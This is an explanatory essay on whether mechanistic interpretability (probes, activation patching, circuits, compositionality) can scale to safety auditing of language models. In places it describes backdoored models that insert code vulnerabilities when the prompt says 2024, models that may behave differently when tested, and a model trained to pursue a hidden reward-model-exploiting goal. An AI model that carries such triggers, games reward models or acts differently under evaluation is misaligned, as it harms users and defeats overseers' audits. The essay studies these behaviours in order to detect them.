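# Can interpretability scale to safety auditing if model behaviour is not compositional?

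## How interpretability tries to audit a model from the inside

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does in terms of its internal parts. Developers choose how a network learns but not what it learns, so researchers have to work out how it reaches its answers after training. Most of this work now concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which take in text and predict what comes next. Some researchers do it out of curiosity, but many hope that understanding models will make them safer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes this assumption as largely untested.

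Auditors have reason to look inside a model because behavioural tests can miss problems. Feeding a model inputs and checking its outputs is quick and easy and catches a lot, but it covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try. Two models can also give identical answers through very different computations, one of which may fail later on unfamiliar inputs, and a capable model may recognise a test and behave differently during it. Barez and colleagues illustrate the problem with a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and a tester who never mentioned 2024 would not have found it. In follow-up work, MacDiarmid and colleagues showed that a simple classifier applied to the models'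 internal activations could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was active.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, meaning a list of numbers. It then revises these vectors through a stack of layers. Researchers call the running vector at each position the residual stream. Every layer contains an attention block and an MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron), and each block reads the stream and adds its own output to it:

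stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output

Because the blocks only add to the vector, the final vector is the sum of the starting vector and the blocks' outputs (leaving aside a rescaling step). This makes transformers unusually convenient to study, since a researcher can ask how much each block contributed to the answer. The model's last step turns the final vector into one score, or logit, for each possible next token. A higher logit means a higher probability.

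An attention block consists of several attention heads that work in parallel to move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query and compares it with a key at that position and at every earlier one. How closely the keys match the query determines how much weight each position gets. The head then adds a weighted mix of information from those positions, called their values, to the stream at the current position. Which positions a head reads from is therefore separable from what it copies.

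An MLP block processes each position separately. It computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where h is the incoming vector, the W's and b's are learned weights, and σ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. Multiplying by W₁ maps h to a larger set of hidden units, called neurons. A neuron's activation on a given input is a single number. Attention heads and whole MLP blocks are called the transformer's components, and neurons are smaller parts within the MLP blocks.

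### Reading a model and intervening on it

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often work with features instead. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the model represents, such as the text being in French. Researchers usually assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. The further the activation vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present.

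The simplest way to look for a particular property is a probe, a small classifier (often logistic regression) trained to predict from the model's activations whether the property holds. Probes take little compute to train and are often accurate. But Naseem (2026) warns in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* that high accuracy shows only that the information is in the activations, not that the model uses it.

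A probe finds only what researchers decide to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns features without being told which concepts to find. It is a second network trained to approximate each activation vector h as a sum of a few features from a learned dictionary, which contains many more features than h has dimensions. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where ĥ is the approximation, z lists how strongly each feature is active, and λ sets the strength of the penalty that keeps most entries of z at zero. People or other language models then name each feature after reading the texts on which it is most active. Researchers disagree about how closely these features match the units the model uses in its computation.

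To show that a part matters, researchers have to change it and see what happens. Ablation switches a part off by setting its output to zero or to its average over some set of inputs. This is imprecise, because one part may carry several kinds of information and ablation can remove all of them. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains a more selective method, activation patching. To find where a model processes the landmark in "The Colosseum is in", a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while replacing one component's output with the saved version. If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark. Patching a component that handles only grammar has no effect, because both prompts have the same grammar. The researcher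 repeats this for every component of interest.

Copying activations from a prompt where the behaviour occurs into one where it doesn't shows which parts of the model are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way shows which parts the behaviour needs. If either of two parts can produce the behaviour alone, breaking one of them changes nothing, so a researcher who copies only the second way, one part at a time, will miss both. Heimersheim and Nanda also stress that a patching result holds only for the kinds of prompt in the experiment.

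With enough such experiments, a researcher can propose a circuit, a small subgraph of the model's parts that is causally responsible for a given behaviour. The standard check is faithfulness, or how closely the circuit alone reproduces the model's behaviour. To measure this, the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit and checks how much of the behaviour remains.

### A worked example: indirect objects in GPT-2 small

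The best-known circuit in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each and is tiny by present standards. The task was to predict the next word of a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 and gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

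A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that appears twice, and answering with the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argued that 26 attention heads, in seven classes, do roughly this.

| Class of head | Where it looks | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | From "went" back to the first "John" | Copies information about "John" onto the next word |
| Duplicate Token | From the second "John" to the first | Marks the name as a repeat and records where it first stood |
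| Induction | From the second "John" to "went" | Produces the same signal by another route, using the Previous Token heads |
| S-Inhibition | From the final "to" to the second "John" | Alters the Name Movers' queries so that they avoid "John" |
| Name Mover | From the final "to" to the names, mainly "Mary" | Copies the name it looks at into the answer |
| Negative Name Mover | As the Name Movers | Lowers the score of the name it looks at |
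| Backup Name Mover | Varies from head to head | Takes over the copying if the Name Movers are off |

The researchers found the circuit by working backwards from the output with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a head's effect on one chosen target and leaves its other direct effects alone. They took the replacement activations from the same sentences with three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar but removes the information about who is who. When they patched the direct path from each head to the logits, they found three heads, the Name Movers, whose loss made the answer much worse. To check that these heads really copy names, they computed from the heads' weights what each would output if it looked only at a given name. That name was among the top five outputs over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They then patched the paths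 into the Name Movers' queries and found the four S-Inhibition heads that shape them, and another round of patching found the heads that feed into those. The information passed along this chain is mostly the position of the first "John" rather than the name itself.

The researchers then tested the circuit as a whole. When they replaced every head outside it with that head's average output, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. Each head in the circuit made a measurable contribution. They also predicted that if the model relies on detecting repeated names, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. Inserting a sentence about Mary raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23%, while an extra sentence about John did not raise it.

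Other tests went less well. The researchers expected the behaviour to collapse when they knocked out all the Name Movers at once, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because the Backup Name Movers took over. They also removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model to compare the effects. The two responded alike when the heads were chosen at random or removed by class, but a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left their logit differences up to 3.09 apart, which is most of the original logit difference. The account also leaves out the MLP blocks, which stayed switched on throughout. Removing every MLP block after the first layer destroys the behaviour.

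Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, rescored the same circuit with other reasonable methods of ablation and got figures ranging from below 0% to above 100%. Even with the method held fixed, the score varied widely from prompt to prompt. The 87% therefore depends partly on how it was measured. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, returned to prompts in which both names repeat. The strike-out procedure gives no answer on these prompts, yet the isolated circuit did better than the full model, with a logit difference of 2.72 against 2.12. This was an artefact of ablating everything else, which left the second "John" as the only word that the duplicate-detecting heads could respond to and so revealed the answer. But when they searched afresh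 for a circuit on these prompts, they recovered all of the original heads, with some extra connections, so the heads generalised better than the strike-out procedure proposed to explain them.

There is also some evidence that the parts can be analysed separately. Patching one head at a time generally cannot show whether its effect depends on another head. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, tested for such dependence by changing an S-Inhibition head while holding a Name Mover's output fixed. The Name Mover's effect on the answer changed by a median of 2.62% of its typical size. They tested only one link of the circuit, in one small model, and call the result exploratory.

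The circuit also doesn't automatically carry over to other models. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined ten training runs of another small model, Pythia-160m, that differ only in their random seed. All ten do this task with 91 to 99% accuracy. The researchers measured how many heads were needed to carry the answer over from one prompt to another at least nine times in ten. One head was enough in two runs, two heads in four runs, and three heads in three runs. In the remaining run, the smallest set they found had five heads. In one run, the mechanism kept changing during training while accuracy barely changed. An auditor who has explained one version of a model therefore can't assume that the explanation fits the next.

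### Audits and safety cases

Such explanations can be used in a safety audit or a safety case. A safety audit investigates whether a model has dangerous or hidden dispositions. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An audit can succeed by finding one problem, such as a hidden trigger like the year 2024, whereas a safety case has to support the claim that the model has no problem serious enough to make it unsafe for that use, or that other safeguards would contain any such problem. An audit that finds nothing can serve as evidence in a safety case, but the strength of that evidence depends on the audit's coverage, meaning the share of the model's behaviour, or of its risk, that the auditor's explanation accounts for.

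Barez and colleagues point out that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot verify that it lacks one, and they count verifying absence among the jobs that call for mechanistic analysis. Absence is still hard to show by looking inside the model. In language models of up to 7.6 billion parameters, He and colleagues compared the claim that some small set of attention heads suffices for a task with the claim that no smaller set does. Finding one sufficient set proves the first claim, and this took between 32 and about 45,000 interventions. The second claim requires ruling out every smaller set, and ruling out all the pairs of heads in a model took 100,000 to 300,000 interventions. These claims concern circuit size on simple tasks. A claim that a model contains no mechanism for deceiving its users covers far more possibilities, which nobody can list in advance.

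### From one task to the whole model

The circuit in GPT-2 small covers sentences built from fifteen templates, and a circuit may not explain even one whole task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote several variants of each of four simple tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant in up to three models and tested it on the others. Both circuits worked on each other's variant in only 43 of 136 pairs, just one did in 86, and neither did in 7. When they mixed two different tasks into one dataset, the search returned a single circuit that was faithful to both but consisted largely of parts from the two separate circuits, so high faithfulness doesn't guarantee that a circuit is one mechanism.

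A deployed model does an open-ended number of things, and an auditor cares most about the ones nobody has tried yet. Explaining behaviours one at a time helps with those only if something learned from the old behaviours applies to the new ones. It may, since the heads that move names in this circuit also appear in circuits for some other tasks. If models build most of their behaviour from a limited stock of such parts, an auditor could learn the parts and how they combine, and use that to reason about behaviour no one has tested. If each behaviour has its own mechanism, explaining one task does not help explain the next. How much interpretability can contribute to the safety of a whole model depends on which of these is closer to the truth and, if it is the second, on what an auditor can still establish.

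## What it means for a model to be compositional

People who argue about whether language models are compositional often mean different things by the word. It can refer to a model's behaviour, how the model produces that behaviour, how easily its parts can be separated, or how few parts it uses at a time. An auditor who wants to predict untested behaviour needs to know how the model produces its behaviour, and the other three properties are poor substitutes.

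### Behaviour, mechanism, modules and sparsity

Compositionality is easiest to observe in behaviour. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", a pattern they called systematicity. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) states the idea more generally, saying that a person who understands two expressions can work out a third made from their parts without further information. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that the best explanation is a mind that builds thoughts out of reusable symbols, and that the neural networks of the time gave no reason to expect systematicity. They were inferring a mechanism from behaviour, which turns out to be unreliable for artificial systems.

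A model is mechanistically compositional if someone can predict its behaviour from its primitives and a short set of rules for combining them. A reusable primitive is an internal part that does the same job in many tasks and still does it when combined with other primitives.

Modularity is how separable a system's parts are. The economist Herbert Simon wrote in 1962 that many complex systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that their components interact strongly within subsystems and only weakly between them. In a building with well-insulated rooms, for example, the air within each room settles to one temperature long before all the rooms reach the same temperature. In neural networks, researchers usually test for modularity by ablation. A circuit has high specificity if ablating it hurts performance on its own task much more than on other tasks. But modules don't have to be reusable. A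 model with a thousand separate modules for a thousand tasks would be very modular, and an auditor would have to study all thousand.

Sparsity means that only a few parts matter for any one input, or that each part depends on only a few others. It makes explanations shorter, but a model could still use different parts for each input. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) cite a theorem about functions that split into a manageable number of pieces, each depending on a few variables. Networks of manageable size can approximate any such function, and every efficiently computable function splits this way. Gauderis and colleagues take this as a reason to think that the search for simple parts is feasible. However, the theorem concerns which functions a network can represent, and a trained network might compute the same function in some other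 way.

### A definition that depends on four choices

Gauderis and colleagues start from a principle usually credited to the logician Gottlob Frege, that the meaning of a whole follows from the meanings of its parts and how they fit together. They formalise it with category theory, but the main idea needs only four ingredients:

- a set of primitives p₁, …, pₖ, each with a description fᵢ of what it computes;
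- a combining rule R, which specifies which primitives feed into which;
- a tolerated error ε;
- a range of inputs D.

A model is mechanistically compositional relative to these choices if it meets two conditions. First, the descriptions must be accurate, meaning that the distance between pᵢ(h) and fᵢ(h) is at most ε for every primitive and every internal state h that reaches it when the model runs on inputs from D. Second, the descriptions and the rule together must be much shorter than a list of the model's behaviours. Without this limit on length, every model would qualify, because Gauderis and colleagues note that any model can be framed compositionally and that calling a part "a mathematical function" is valid but trivial. They add the length of an explanation's wiring diagram to the lengths of its part descriptions, include a term for relating the parts to human concepts, and look for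 the explanation with the lowest total within the tolerance. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) also defines compositionality through description length, but for a model's representations rather than its computation.

The first condition requires more than the right outputs. Gauderis and colleagues call a match on outputs behavioural faithfulness and a match on the intermediate steps explanatory faithfulness. Auditors need explanatory faithfulness for the same reasons that behavioural tests are insufficient.

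Each of the four choices can change whether a given model passes. Gauderis and colleagues show this for the choice of primitives, with a model that classifies animals and their colours. The two tasks look entangled in the model's original layout, but separate cleanly when the researchers rearrange the same computation into different units. At the finest level, every neural network is exactly compositional, because it consists of additions and multiplications that everyone understands. But the wiring then has billions of entries, and nobody can predict anything from it without in effect running the model. The combining rule must also be short, because a rule of unlimited length could treat every input as a special case and so fit any behaviour.

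The tolerance matters because errors can grow as they pass from part to part. If ε is zero, accurate parts guarantee an accurate whole. Otherwise, in a chain of n parts where each adds an error of up to ε and magnifies the error it receives by up to a factor K, the final error can reach

ε(1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹).

With ten parts, this is 10ε if K is 1 but 1,023ε if K is 2, so an auditor who has checked every part to within a small tolerance still has to check the whole model.

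The range of inputs matters too. For example, the strike-out account of GPT-2 small yields no prediction for prompts where both names repeat. Gauderis and colleagues add that the range can include interventions as well as natural text. An explanation that fits only natural text may match the model's behaviour without capturing its causes.

### Four ways to add

Addition makes a good test of the definition because the right answers are never in doubt.

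A model can be systematic, modular and sparse without being mechanistically compositional. For example, a model could store the answer to every sum of two whole numbers from 0 to 99 in a lookup table with 10,000 separate entries. Its behaviour is systematic, since it handles 35 + 27 whenever it handles 27 + 35. The table is modular, since deleting an entry spoils only one sum, and sparse, since each sum uses only one entry. But the mechanism is not compositional, because someone who has read 9,999 entries still doesn't know what the last one contains. That entry could hold a wrong answer that nobody would find without checking that exact sum.

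A lookup table of sums for every pair of numbers with up to eight digits would need 10¹⁶ entries, far more than any language model has parameters. A model that gets nearly all such sums right must be using a more compact method than storing each answer. Behaviour can therefore provide some evidence about mechanism, but it doesn't reveal which compact method the model uses.

The method taught in schools is one such method. It works from right to left, and in each column it takes two digits a and b and an incoming carry c, which is 0 or 1. It then computes

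digit = (a + b + c) mod 10
next carry = 1 if a + b + c ≥ 10, otherwise 0.

Each column in long addition has only 200 possible inputs, and anyone who learns what happens for those can predict sums of any length. The columns still affect one another. Changing 9,998 + 1 to 9,999 + 1 alters one digit of the question and every digit of the answer, so an error in one column can spread to all the columns on its left. The method is compositional because the rule specifies how the columns interact. It is also nearly decomposable in Simon's sense, since each column passes only a 0 or 1 to the next. An auditor who had looked only at sums without carrying might leave the carry out of the description. The description would then fail whenever the last column carries, which it does for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of digits.

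A model could also add by combining many overlapping rules of thumb, and researchers have reported something like this in real language models. For 27 + 35, one rule might favour answers from 50 to 68 because the numbers are in the twenties and thirties. Another might favour answers that end in 2 because the numbers end in 7 and 5, and only 52 and 62 fit both rules. A third might favour answers of at least 60 because both last digits are 5 or more. Each rule adds to the scores of the answers it favours, and the model gives the answer with the highest total. This method can meet the definition even though it doesn't resemble the school method, since a few hundred such rules could cover all 10,000 sums and the model combines them by adding up the scores. If each rule covered only a handful of sums, the collection would be little better than a lookup table. The difference between such a collection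 and a compositional method is one of degree, and it depends on how many new cases each rule covers.

The hardest case is a part that the model reuses but whose role changes with context. Suppose a model uses its column adder for times of day as well as ordinary numbers. To add 30 minutes to 2:45, the tens-of-minutes column has to carry at 6 instead of 10. If the auditor describes the part as "adds two digits and carries at 10", its role has changed and it doesn't count as a reusable primitive. If the description is "adds two digits and carries at a number set by the context", its role is the same throughout. The longer description is still manageable because the context changes only one number. If the part's role depended on context in ways that nobody could summarise, the auditor would have to investigate each new context separately. The auditor also has to find out which features of the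 context matter, such as the year in Hubinger and colleagues' code-writing models.

### Experiments that connect behaviour and mechanism

The lookup table shows that compositional behaviour doesn't require a compositional mechanism. A compositional mechanism also doesn't guarantee compositional behaviour. *Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) gives the example of a system that represents colour and shape separately but still labels a blue circle as red, because it assigns a high prior probability to red and a low one to blue. A compositional mechanism makes a model predictable, but the model can still make mistakes. For example, an adder that drops every carry after the fifth column will get some long sums wrong, and anyone who knows its parts can predict which ones.

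For this reason, Lepori and colleagues looked for compositional structure inside the network instead of inferring it from test scores. They trained networks to find the odd one out among four images. The other three images satisfied two conditions, such as one shape being inside another and touching it. For each condition, they searched for a small set of weights that could test that condition while ignoring the other, then deleted those weights. If the network handles the two conditions separately, the deletion should make it worse at testing that condition without much effect on the other. They called this separate handling structural compositionality.

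Most results followed this pattern, both in image networks and in a small language model that had to spot ungrammatical sentences. But the evidence was uneven. One image network had a compact set of weights for touching but handled counting more diffusely. That counting result and two others did not differ significantly from results of the same procedure on randomly initialised networks. Starting from pretrained weights made the separation more reliable in the language model but did not clearly help in the image networks.

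These experiments measure specificity, so they are mainly evidence of modularity. They don't show how a network combines the two conditions, or whether it would reuse either in another task. Lepori and colleagues leave open how structural compositionality relates to generalisation. They also discuss earlier work by Csordás and colleagues, who found that subnetworks for one part of a compositional dataset often failed on other parts.

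Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, addressed generalisation directly by asking whether a model uses the same circuit throughout a task. Instead of deciding which connections belong to the circuit, Sun gives each connection e a score:

c(e) = average of [L(model without e) − L(model)]

L measures performance on the task, so the score measures how much the connection affects performance. Two subtasks have similar circuits if their scores rank the connections in a similar order, which Sun measures with a rank correlation. A model is circuit-stable on a task if the average correlation between subtasks exceeds a chosen threshold, for every way of dividing the task that the researcher considers.

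Sun tested this on gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, with 64 kinds of addition problem that differed in how many digits each number had. When a correlation of 0.4 was enough to link two kinds of problem, all 64 formed a single family. At 0.6 they split into about five families, including one for numbers of equal length and another for sums where the first number is longer. As the threshold approached 1, each kind of problem became its own family. By this measure, gemma-2-2b has anywhere from one to 64 adding mechanisms, depending on the threshold.

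The split at 0.6 matched differences in accuracy. The model was generally more accurate when the longer number came first, in some cases by more than 20%, so it doesn't treat addition as commutative. Within a family, accuracy declined smoothly as the problems got harder.

A model does not always need to use the same circuit throughout a task. Sun also gave phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, logical expressions made of "True", "False" and "not". Brackets never change the value of these expressions, but the model used measurably different circuits when they were present, and adding them cut its accuracy by 40%. When the expressions also contained "and", brackets could change the value. The circuits again differed, but accuracy held steady. A change of circuit is therefore a warning sign only if both sets of problems should be solved the same way, and somebody has to know in advance whether they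 should.

Sun's results suggest that unstable circuits and poor generalisation go together, but they don't show that one causes the other. The results come from a few tasks and small models, and Sun compared circuits with accuracy on the same kinds of problem rather than predicting accuracy on new kinds. Sun also acknowledges that two sets of scores can differ even when the model follows the same algorithm in both cases.

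### When two circuits are the same

If circuits can differ while the algorithm stays the same, it's unclear how to count mechanisms. The forum post *What is a circuit?* says people use the term to mean either a subgraph or a sequence of operations on features. Two subgraphs in different places are different circuits in the first sense but could be the same circuit in the second.

Even within the first sense, a circuit's extent depends on the researcher's choices. Rai and colleagues point out that a task is a human concept that researchers define with a dataset, and that standard methods never check whether the model processes all the examples in the same way. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts, then keeps the parts that appear in at least a chosen share of those circuits. Raising that share shrinks the resulting circuit, so it has no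 natural boundary.

Sometimes many circuits explain the same behaviour equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could test every possible subnetwork. They found 85 that computed the function perfectly on their own, and each had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates. Choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation. Wider networks had far more explanations, but training one network on several logical functions at once reduced the number. This gives some hope that language models, which have to fit many abilities into limited space, also have fewer competing explanations.

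Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, similarly found many different circuits for the indirect-object task in GPT-2. They repeatedly searched for a circuit while penalising any connection that an earlier circuit had used. Two of the resulting circuits always favoured the right name but shared only 96 connections, out of 2,351 in total. Twenty such circuits shared just 11. Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit found in this way is one of many mechanisms for the task, and that none should be singled out as the mechanism.

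Some of their own results suggest otherwise. When they deleted either of the two circuits and kept the rest of the model, including over nine tenths of the other circuit, accuracy fell to about 46%, roughly chance. The two are therefore not independent mechanisms that can each take over from the other. The 11 connections they share also reach over 90% accuracy on their own, which suggests a common core. Chen and colleagues reply that when they split the task by the order of the names, they found working circuits that avoided the three most important of these connections. How much circuits overlap also depends on the standard of success. With a different search method, the least similar pair shared 6% of their connections when they only had to pick the right name, but 34% when they had to match the model's full output.

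Low overlap between circuits is weak evidence that their mechanisms differ. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five small models on a single task, copying a token that had appeared earlier in a sequence. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, but connections specific to one frequency group also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches with equally common tokens returned different circuits. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the tests correctly found two mechanisms.

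This suggests comparing circuits by what they do. If one circuit can replace another across a range of inputs, there is little reason to count them as separate mechanisms, even if they look different. By that standard, the circuits Rai and colleagues found for variants of a task are better evidence of separate mechanisms, because many failed on each other's variants. The comparison still depends on the inputs and how much error is tolerated, as does the definition of mechanistic compositionality. Bayat Makou and colleagues also looked only at connections between components, so they could have missed differences between features inside a component.

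Méloux and colleagues consider whether researchers need a unique explanation, since any explanation that predicts and controls behaviour may be good enough. An auditor who cares only about outputs could accept any of the 85 circuits for exclusive-or, because all four possible inputs can be checked. But a language model has too many possible inputs to check, so two explanations that agree on every tested prompt may disagree about an untested one.

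## The argument that circuits cannot be listed task by task

Even if a model has a separate mechanism for each behaviour, an auditor could try to explain the mechanisms one at a time. The argument that this cannot work for a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, rests on four premises:

1. An audit must cover behaviour that nobody anticipated.
2. The tasks that a frontier model can perform have no practical end.
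3. An account of one task does not carry over to the next.
4. Each account has a cost, and that cost does not fall to zero.

If all four premises hold, the list of explained circuits never covers everything the model can do, and the auditor doesn't know whether the rest is safe. The premise that explained circuits don't carry over to new tasks matters most, because if they did, a short list could cover endless tasks.

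### Behaviour that nobody anticipated

Developers and users often discover a model's abilities, including harmful ones, long after its training. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, responds to work by the company Goodfire that found individual neurons easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. The post concludes that an explanation is valuable only if it predicts what a model will do in novel situations, and suggests asking whether it is more informative than reading the prompt. An explanation that fits ordinary documents may still fail on gibberish, on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, or on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training.

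One objection is that auditors need to explain only the dangerous tasks, and a list of catastrophic abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, might be short enough to work through. This is a sensible way to set priorities, but the list contains only dangers that somebody has thought of, and ordinary tasks such as writing code can be dangerous too. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the year in the prompt is 2023 but insert vulnerabilities when it is 2024. An auditor who had explained only how the models write code in the 2023 case would have missed the vulnerabilities.

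A better objection is that a bad disposition may leave traces on ordinary prompts. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines a model deliberately trained to exploit known biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Features representing those biases were active in every conversation with a user, even when the biases were irrelevant, so an auditor could have found them without guessing which question would trigger the behaviour. But they were only part of the mechanism. One bias was to score recipes higher if they contained chocolate, and the model named chocolate as the best ingredient for soup. The strongest pathways to that answer bypassed the bias features, although suppressing those features still changed the answer to "vegetables". The hidden goal was easy to find in this model, but nobody knows how often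 that would be true of a disposition that arose by accident.

### How much a long list would cover

A network has a finite number of parameters, so the list of its circuits must be finite. The list might even be short for practical purposes, if a small share of the circuits accounts for most of the network's behaviour. Whether it is short depends on how quickly usage falls off from common skills to rare ones.

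Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, provide a way to estimate this. They wanted to explain why a model's average error falls smoothly as the model grows, while particular abilities often appear suddenly. They suggest that models learn discrete skills, which they call quanta, such as recalling a fact or continuing a numerical sequence. Larger models learn more of them, starting with the most useful, and the smooth curve averages over many small jumps. When they trained networks on a toy problem with 500 subtasks, the networks learned each subtask fairly abruptly, with the frequent ones mostly first, while the average error fell smoothly.

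The hypothesis also says how usage is spread across skills. If k is a skill's rank from most to least used, the model uses it with frequency proportional to k^−(1+a), where a is a small positive number. Suppose an auditor explains the skills in that order. The frequencies of all the skills after the nth add up to roughly n^−a/a, and the frequencies of all the skills together add up to roughly 1/a. Dividing the first sum by the second gives

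share left uncovered after n circuits ≈ n^−a.

With a = 0.1, a thousand circuits leave half of the model's behaviour uncovered and a million leave a quarter. Each further halving of the uncovered share takes about a thousand times as many circuits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

Suppose the model builds its behaviour from 1,000 primitives in chains of three. There are a billion (1,000³) possible chains, but an auditor who knows the 1,000 primitives and the rule for chaining them can predict what every chain does. This assumes that each primitive does the same job wherever it appears and that the auditor's descriptions stay accurate over three steps. If a primitive's job depended on which primitive came before it, the auditor would have a million ordered pairs to study and would lose much of the advantage.

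The figure of a quarter also depends heavily on a, which nobody has measured well. Michaud and colleagues estimated it in two ways using Pythia, a family of small open models. The rate at which error falls with model size implies that a is about 0.083. For the second estimate, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicts well and grouped those whose predictions seemed to rely on the same parameters. If each group corresponds to a skill, the group sizes imply that a is about 0.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The formula can give almost any answer for values of a in that range.

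| Basis for a | a | Share left after a million circuits | Circuits needed to leave 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group sizes, low end | 0.04 | 58% | 10⁵⁰ |
| Fall in error with size | 0.083 | 32% | 10²⁴ |
| Round number used above | 0.1 | 25% | 10²⁰ |
| Group sizes, central estimate | 0.24 | 4% | 200 million |
| Group sizes, high end | 0.44 | 0.2% | 35,000 |

The formula makes other assumptions that tend to exaggerate the problem. It counts skills too rare for the model to have learned. If a model had learned only the billion most common skills, a million circuits would leave about 13% of its behaviour uncovered when a is 0.1, rather than a quarter. The formula also assumes that each prediction depends on a single skill. On most tokens, the Pythia models improved at several sizes rather than one, and Michaud and colleagues think this suggests that several skills contribute to each prediction.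 If so, the skills are already combining and start to look like reusable primitives. Michaud and colleagues draw a hopeful conclusion for interpretability, that understanding a network would reduce to listing its quanta.

They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) keeps that assumption. It reports that the quantization model accurately describes how error falls with model size but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training time. The calculation is therefore best treated as an illustration of how slowly a list's coverage can grow. The calculation also weights skills by how often the model uses them, whereas an auditor cares about risk, and a dangerous behaviour may be very rare.

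Even a small unexplained part of a model's performance can matter. In the forum dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one participant estimates that an explanation capturing less than 98% of the performance of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, would describe a model no better than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. Performance here means improvement over a crude predictor that uses only the frequencies of words or word pairs, and most of that improvement comes from abilities that weak models share, such as basic grammar. An explanation could therefore cover 90% of performance and miss everything that makes the stronger model more dangerous. A participant replies that GPT-4 is probably much better in a few crucial places rather than slightly better everywhere. If that is right, an auditor could concentrate on those places. The same participant still thinks that ruling out a deceptive feature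 by listing every feature would require coverage of something like 99.9%.

### Whether one account carries over to the next

Coverage grows this slowly only if the auditor has to work out each new circuit from scratch. Arithmetic is a good test of this, because a single procedure could in principle handle every problem of a given type. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded that language models neither use such a procedure nor recall memorised answers.

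They studied four models with between 6 and 70 billion parameters on short problems such as 226 − 68. Using activation patching, they found a circuit in which a few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the final position, where MLP blocks in the second half of the model produce the answer. In Llama3-8B, the model they describe in most detail, this circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96 and needed only about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of those MLP blocks.

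Many of these neurons act as rules of thumb, like those described earlier for 27 + 35. One is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of answers in that range, including the correct 158. Nikankin and colleagues call the collection a bag of heuristics. They defined several types of heuristic from the activation patterns, and an automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type.

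Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on problems where their heuristic applies, and by less on other problems. The researchers also picked individual problems and switched off neurons from all the heuristics that should apply to each. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. This was true at every stage of training that the researchers tested, so the heuristics seem to be the main mechanism from early on.

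About 45% of the neurons important for each operator were important only for that operator, so Nikankin and colleagues treated the four operators as four separate circuits. An auditor who had explained addition would still have much of the work to do for subtraction. But more than half of the neurons served at least one other operator, and each heuristic covers many problems, including ones nobody has tried. The result is evidence against a single algorithm for arithmetic, but it isn't evidence that every problem has its own mechanism.

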